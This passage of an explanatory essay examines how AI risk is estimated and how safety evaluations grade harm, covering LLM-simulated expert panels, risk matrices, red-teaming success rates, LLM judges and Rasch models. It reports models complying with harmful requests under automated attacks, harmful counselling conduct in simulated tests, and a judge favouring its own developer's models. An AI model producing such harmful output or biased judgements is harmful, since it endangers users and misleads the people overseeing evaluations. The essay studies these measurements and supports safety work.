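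Feedback can also spread a mistake. One ransomware question gave the average ransom paid ($550,000) and the share of victims who pay (30%), and asked how AI would change the ransom. Four of the five panellists in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, while the human experts had started from $550,000. In the Claude panel, the one persona that had read the question as the humans did saw that its estimate was an outlier and lowered it from $575,000 to $275,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. Members of human Delphi panels also see one another's answers, so a misreading of an ambiguous detail, such as the $20 billion threshold, could spread in the same way.

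The results were mixed when models were compared with human panels. Two groups of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance of successful malware development, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one of the groups by 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8. All these models are now old, and none of the tasks asked for probabilities over severity levels. Estimating an agent's success rate from the results of similar agents is also much easier than estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

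### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid that places each risk in a cell according to its likelihood and severity. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts matrices as well as scores and probability distributions. One of its examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a risk matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix uses the Delphi study's severity bands and defines "unlikely" as 1% to 10% and "possible" as 10% to 50%. The expected loss from an unlikely, severe risk could then be anywhere from $1 million (a 1% chance of losing $100 million) to $1 billion (a 10% chance of losing $10 billion). An 11% chance of losing $110 million would rank above a 9% chance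 of losing $9 billion, because both are severe but only the first is "possible". Yet its expected loss is about $12 million, against $810 million for the other.

A matrix also forces an assessor to choose one severity for each risk. Dangerous capabilities could go under "catastrophic" with a likelihood of about 20%, or under "substantial" with a much higher likelihood, and neither cell shows the distribution the experts gave.

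The argument for keeping matrices is that precise numbers can mislead too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites Cox's warning that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. It adds that harms such as discrimination are hard to quantify, and that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI.

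*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for such cases. Assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. This spares them from inventing a precise probability, but two risks in the same pair of bands can still have expected losses that differ roughly a hundredfold.

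### Quantitative risk models

A risk model breaks a harm into steps that are easier to estimate than the whole. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts give a best guess and a range for each factor, first without AI and then for AI systems with given benchmark scores. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from these ranges and multiplies the four values. This produces a distribution of yearly damage, which gives the probability that damage will exceed any chosen amount.

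This avoids several of the survey's problems. Losses are measured in dollars per year, so there are no gaps between bands and no level numbers to average. The forecasts are also easier to check. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times the usual damage. If reported damage doesn't rise, the modellers know that something is wrong.

The weakness of this kind of model is that errors multiply. The ransomware questions in *Scalable Delphi* came from such a model, which assumes that without AI, 10 groups of attackers would each make 200 attempts. The table shows the final median estimates for the most capable AI.

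| Panel | Groups | Attempts per group | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The Claude panel's total is 13 times the human experts' total, before accounting for success rate or damage. Lorenz and Fritz found that the written reasons did not explain this difference, because both model panels cited the same limits on the number of attacks.

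The method also covers only harms with a clear chain of events. Murray and colleagues intend it for cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and don't claim it works for slower effects such as disruption of the labour market. A distribution over severity levels may therefore still be the most practical forecast for inequality and unemployment, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations in the Delphi study.

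## Safety evaluations that grade harm

Safety evaluations grade a language model's answers to risky requests on severity scales similar to those that expert surveys use for future harm, but most report only a failure rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Of these, 66 reported the share of attempts that succeeded.

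### From a prompt to a failure rate

A graded evaluation has four steps:

1. Evaluators collect prompts, some of them harmless and some dangerous.
2. The tested model answers each prompt, often several times.
3. An LLM judge reads each conversation and gives the answer a severity level.
4. Evaluators reduce the levels to a failure rate (the share of answers at or above a cut-off), a mean or a distribution.

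*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI safety evaluation that grades harm, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and four answers to each. The judge must identify the type of harm, consider how likely and how severe it would be, and then write a single number from 0 to 3. That number doesn't record any doubt the judge had between two levels.

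The fourth step can discard even more. The table shows invented results for two models that each answered 1,000 prompts.

| Level | Model C: answers | Model D: answers | C: this level or worse | D: this level or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 850 | 900 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 Minor | 90 | 40 | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 Substantial | 50 | 25 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 Severe | 9 | 25 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
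| 5 Catastrophic | 1 | 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If failure starts at level 3, both models fail 6% of the time, although D gives ten times as many catastrophic answers. D looks safer if failure starts at level 2, and C looks safer if it starts at level 4. The mean level is 1.22 for C and 1.21 for D, which slightly favours D, but the mean has the same weakness as any average of level numbers. The four failure rates together determine the whole distribution, just as a forecast's exceedance probabilities do.

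The level also depends on what the judge is told about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) had OpenAI's o3 rate health and financial advice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The same advice averaged about 5 when o3 was given no information about the user and about 3 when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a low income, high debt and little support. The researchers did not check these ratings against human ones.

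### Milder failures in GPT-5

OpenAI used severity grades to compare two ways of training a model to handle dangerous requests. Refusal training teaches the model either to comply or to refuse. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. The safety score runs from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for none, so a mild violation lowers the combined score less than a serious one.

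In the evaluation, one judge marked answers as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. Another judge, which did not see the policy, graded the harm as negligible, low, moderate or high. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were graded moderate or high, compared with 42.7% for the older o3.

These are shares of the unsafe answers, which can mislead. If model C stopped giving answers at level 2, the share of its unsafe answers at level 4 or worse would rise from 10 in 150 (7%) to 10 in 60 (17%), although the number of severe answers would stay the same. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 still holds because GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its advantage is even larger as a share of all answers.

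GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model failed slightly more often than the refusal model. But across all malicious prompts, fewer of its failures were highly harmful, and Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild. A pass/fail evaluation would have shown only the higher failure rate.

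People also rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). How much GPT-5 improved on o3 depends on how one summarises the ratings. Its mean rating was 2.59, against 2.46 for o3, and 90% of its answers were rated 2 or 3, against 85%. Both gains look modest, but the share of answers rated 0 fell by half.

### Models with equal error rates and different errors

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) checks whether factual errors show the pattern of models C and D. LLM judges graded 21 open-weight models' answers to 10,000 questions on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (invented information), in half-point steps. The scale measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it would do.

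Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula from seismology:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m,

where N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or worse. A larger b means that severe errors are rarer relative to mild ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. Each additional point of severity therefore divides the number of errors by about 4.5 for DeepSeek and by about 13 for Ministral. If the two models made equally many errors of at least severity 2, DeepSeek would make about 8.6 times as many of severity 4.

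Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b (their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap). This count relies on human ratings, and with LLM judges alone it was 31. The lower count is safer because the human raters graded only 519 answers from 15 models, which form only 105 pairs. About 35 answers per model is also very few for estimating how rare the worst errors are.

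The LLM judges often disagreed. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores, was 0.37 for a single LLM judge and 0.66 for a single human rater. When Wang merged the nine grades into five, the ranking of the models by b changed so much that its rank correlation with the original was only 0.16. On a five-level severity scale, failure rates at fixed cut-offs are probably more reliable than a fitted slope.

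### Eight evaluators and the same answers

Wan and colleagues tested how much a failure rate depends on the evaluator. They used an automated attack to make two small Llama models answer 520 harmful requests each, and one researcher labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. They then applied eight evaluators from the literature to the same answers.

The attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, according to the human labels. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool, so the two tools ranked the models' safety in opposite orders. The classifier missed most of the fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 wrote, while the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

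Four of the evaluators were prompts for GPT-4o, an older model. The table compares them with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate harm from 1 to 5, no criteria (3 or more counts) | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| Rate safety from 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 |
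| Yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| Yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 |

Raising the cut-off to count only ratings of 5, as some papers do, reduces the first prompt's success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The second prompt's rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off because its scores clustered at 0 and 10, so the judge behaved almost like a yes/no judge despite having eleven available scores.

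The yes/no prompts agreed better with the human labels, but those labels were also yes/no, which gave them an advantage. The prompts also differed in other ways, and another annotator might have put the cutoff between yes and no elsewhere.

Changing the definition of harm in the prompt may not change the judge's cut-off. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges with altered safety definitions and found that they mostly kept the cut-off they had learned in training. Evaluators who want a different cut-off should therefore ask the judge for a harm level and apply the cut-off afterwards.

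### Judges that put answers in the wrong order

If an evaluator rates harmless answers above harmful ones, no cut-off can separate the two correctly. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) tested nearly 20 evaluators for this error. For each harmful request, it used four harmful answers and eight that the researchers considered harmless. The harmless ones included refusals, replies to unrelated requests, repetitions of the request and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide. An evaluator earned half a point for rating all four harmful answers above the refusals and other safe answers, and the other half for also rating them above the irrelevant and useless ones.

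The best average, 0.823, came from a simple statistic that measures how many words of a reference harmful answer also appear in the answer being graded. The best prompt for an LLM judge reached 0.750, and a widely used prompt with a scale from 1 to 5 reached only 0.559. The judge using that 1-to-5 prompt gave repetitions of the request an average rating of 4.66 and the harmful answers from one attack method an average of 4.01. Any cut-off low enough to catch those harmful answers would also count most of the repetitions as failures.

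The same prompt also rated irrelevant answers as very harmful. Each request had three irrelevant answers, and the highest rating among them averaged 4.41 across requests. These ratings are easier to defend, because Yang and colleagues took the answers from harmful replies to other requests, so the text was dangerous even though it didn't answer the question.

### Severity levels checked with yes/no verdicts

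*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as counsellors for simulated mental-health clients. GPT-4o-mini rated the counsellor's conduct from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm), and any rating of 2 or more counted as a successful attack. Between 91% and 99.7% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. But level 2 is labelled "Minimal Concern", and the system stopped pressing a counsellor as soon as a conversation reached that level, so we can't tell from the results how much worse the conversations would have become.

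Two counselling experts checked 100 of the dialogues, but judged only whether each was harmful. The judge agreed with them on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, with a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa was much lower than the raw agreement because it discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when raters call most dialogues harmful. The first expert's figures imply that they called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, so a judge that called everything harmful would have agreed with them 90% of the time, more often than GPT-4o-mini did (87%). The second expert called only about 67 of 90 harmful, so such a judge would have agreed 74% of the time, less often than GPT-4o-mini (80%).

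The check doesn't test the difference between levels 2 and 5. Even on the yes/no question, a second LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed with GPT-4o-mini only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the counsellor model.

### Adding up uncertain judgements

Recording a single level per answer can also bias the failure rate. Suppose a judge is certain about 900 of 1,000 answers and puts 15 of them at level 4 or worse, which counts as a failure. For each of the other 100, it gives level 3 a probability of 0.55 and level 4 a probability of 0.45. Counting only the most probable levels gives 15 failures, or 1.5%. Adding up the probabilities gives 15 + 45 = 60 expected failures, or 6.0%.

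The interval around this rate should reflect both the judge's doubt and the chance involved in choosing the prompts. Evaluators can estimate it by simulation:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the original set, allowing repeats.
2. Draw one level for each answer from the judge's distribution.
3. Calculate the failure rate at every cut-off.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results.

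In the example, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 7.5%. If the model answered each prompt several times, step 1 should keep the answers to the same prompt together, because they tend to be similar.

The method relies on calibrated probabilities. Judges' token probabilities are usually too close to certainty, so evaluators should first correct them with labelled answers.

### Strict and lenient judges

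The simulated interval also leaves out the error that arises because a judge may be too strict or too lenient with every answer. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges grade 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human grades were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted grades by up to 133 points. In a safety evaluation, a shift like that would look like a change in the tested model.

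The many-facet Rasch model separates the judge's strictness from the harmfulness of the answer. For neighbouring levels k and k + 1, it assumes that

ln(P_(k+1) / P_k) = θ − λ − τ_k,

where P_k is the probability that the judge chooses level k, θ is the harmfulness of the answer, λ is the leniency of the judge and τ_k is the threshold between the two levels. (Psychometricians call λ the rater's severity, which would be confusing on a scale of harm.) *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a version with an extra term for each quality under assessment, separately for human and LLM raters.

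For an answer with θ = 1 and thresholds of −1, 0, 1 and 2, the right-hand side for a strict judge with λ = 0 is 2, 1, 0 and −1 at the four thresholds. Level 2 is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as level 1, level 3 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as level 2, level 4 is as likely as level 3, and level 5 is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times as likely as level 4. For a lenient judge with λ = 1, each right-hand side is lower by 1.

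| Judge | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (λ = 0) | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 49% |
| Lenient (λ = 1) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 15% |

If the strict judge graded one company's model and the lenient judge graded another's, identical answers would receive very different rates of severe harm. When both judges grade some of the same answers, evaluators can estimate λ for each judge and calculate the rates a single judge would have given both models.

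Comparing judges with one another doesn't show which of them is right, so an evaluation needs some human-labelled answers to set the zero point. In the worst case in Sunkavalli's experiment, this reduced the share of wrong fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. The basic model also assumes that a judge treats every company's models alike. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* estimates that GPT-4 favoured models from its own developer by 0.41 on the logarithmic scale, which would raise the chance of winning an even comparison from 50% to 60%. An evaluation that compares companies needs an extra term for this bias.

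Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the Rasch model to hate speech, which is closer to harm than essays are. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to rate more leniently (correlation 0.52). Switching to a newer, more capable judge could therefore lower a measured harm rate even if the tested model had not changed.

The Rasch model can also reveal rating levels that don't work. The thresholds should rise from one level to the next, but they did not for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so some middle levels were never the most likely rating, however hateful the comment was. Agreement between the LLMs didn't reveal this problem, as they agreed closely on the violence question. The usual remedy is to merge levels, and the questionnaire's developers had already reduced the genocide question to yes or no because human raters had the same difficulty.

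### Scoring a judge against a panel

Nobody acts on an answer given in a safety test, so its severity level can't be checked against an outcome the way a rain forecast can. Evaluators can only compare the judge with other raters. When these raters disagree, a proper score can use all their labels. Suppose ten people rate an answer as follows.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
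|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel (share of ten people) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Judge E | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Judge F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The evaluator calculates each judge's ranked probability score (RPS) against each person's label and averages the ten scores. Lower is better, and judge E gets 0.4325 while judge F gets 0.60. The lowest possible average is 0.42, which a judge gets only by reproducing the panel's distribution. That minimum measures how much the panel disagrees, so evaluators should report it beside the judge's score.

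Scoring against only the panel's most common label, level 4, reverses the result. Judge F then gets a perfect 0 and judge E gets 0.1025, so this method would reward a judge for leaving out real disagreement within the panel. With yes/no labels, like those in the mental-health benchmark, a judge's distribution can be scored at only one cut-point.

A good score shows agreement with this panel, which may be wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. A panel that knows nothing about the user could also miss the dangers that Kempermann and colleagues found for vulnerable people.

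### The case for pass/fail

A pass/fail result is easy to understand and check. If a reliable judge finds no failures among 1,000 answers to different prompts, the failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.3%. The results of Wan and colleagues suggest that raters may also agree better on one clearly defined cutoff than on four. A scale adds little for some requests. For example, any working instructions for a biological weapon are unacceptable, so finely grading their usefulness wouldn't change the decision.

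Release decisions also need a limit set before the results are known. A company might decide to release a model only if at most 2% of its answers are at level 4 or worse. Model C would pass with 1.0% (95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%), and model D would fail with 3.5% (2.5% to 4.8%). Under a limit of 12% at level 2 or worse, D would pass and C would fail. If the company chose between these rules after seeing the results, it could release whichever model it preferred.

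Evaluators can keep most of these advantages and still separate mild failures from severe ones by asking two yes/no questions with written criteria. The first could be whether the answer breaks the policy at all, and the second whether it would give real help to someone planning serious harm. They would set a limit for each question before testing starts. If the judge also grades severity, evaluators can publish the number of answers at each level so that readers can apply their own limits.
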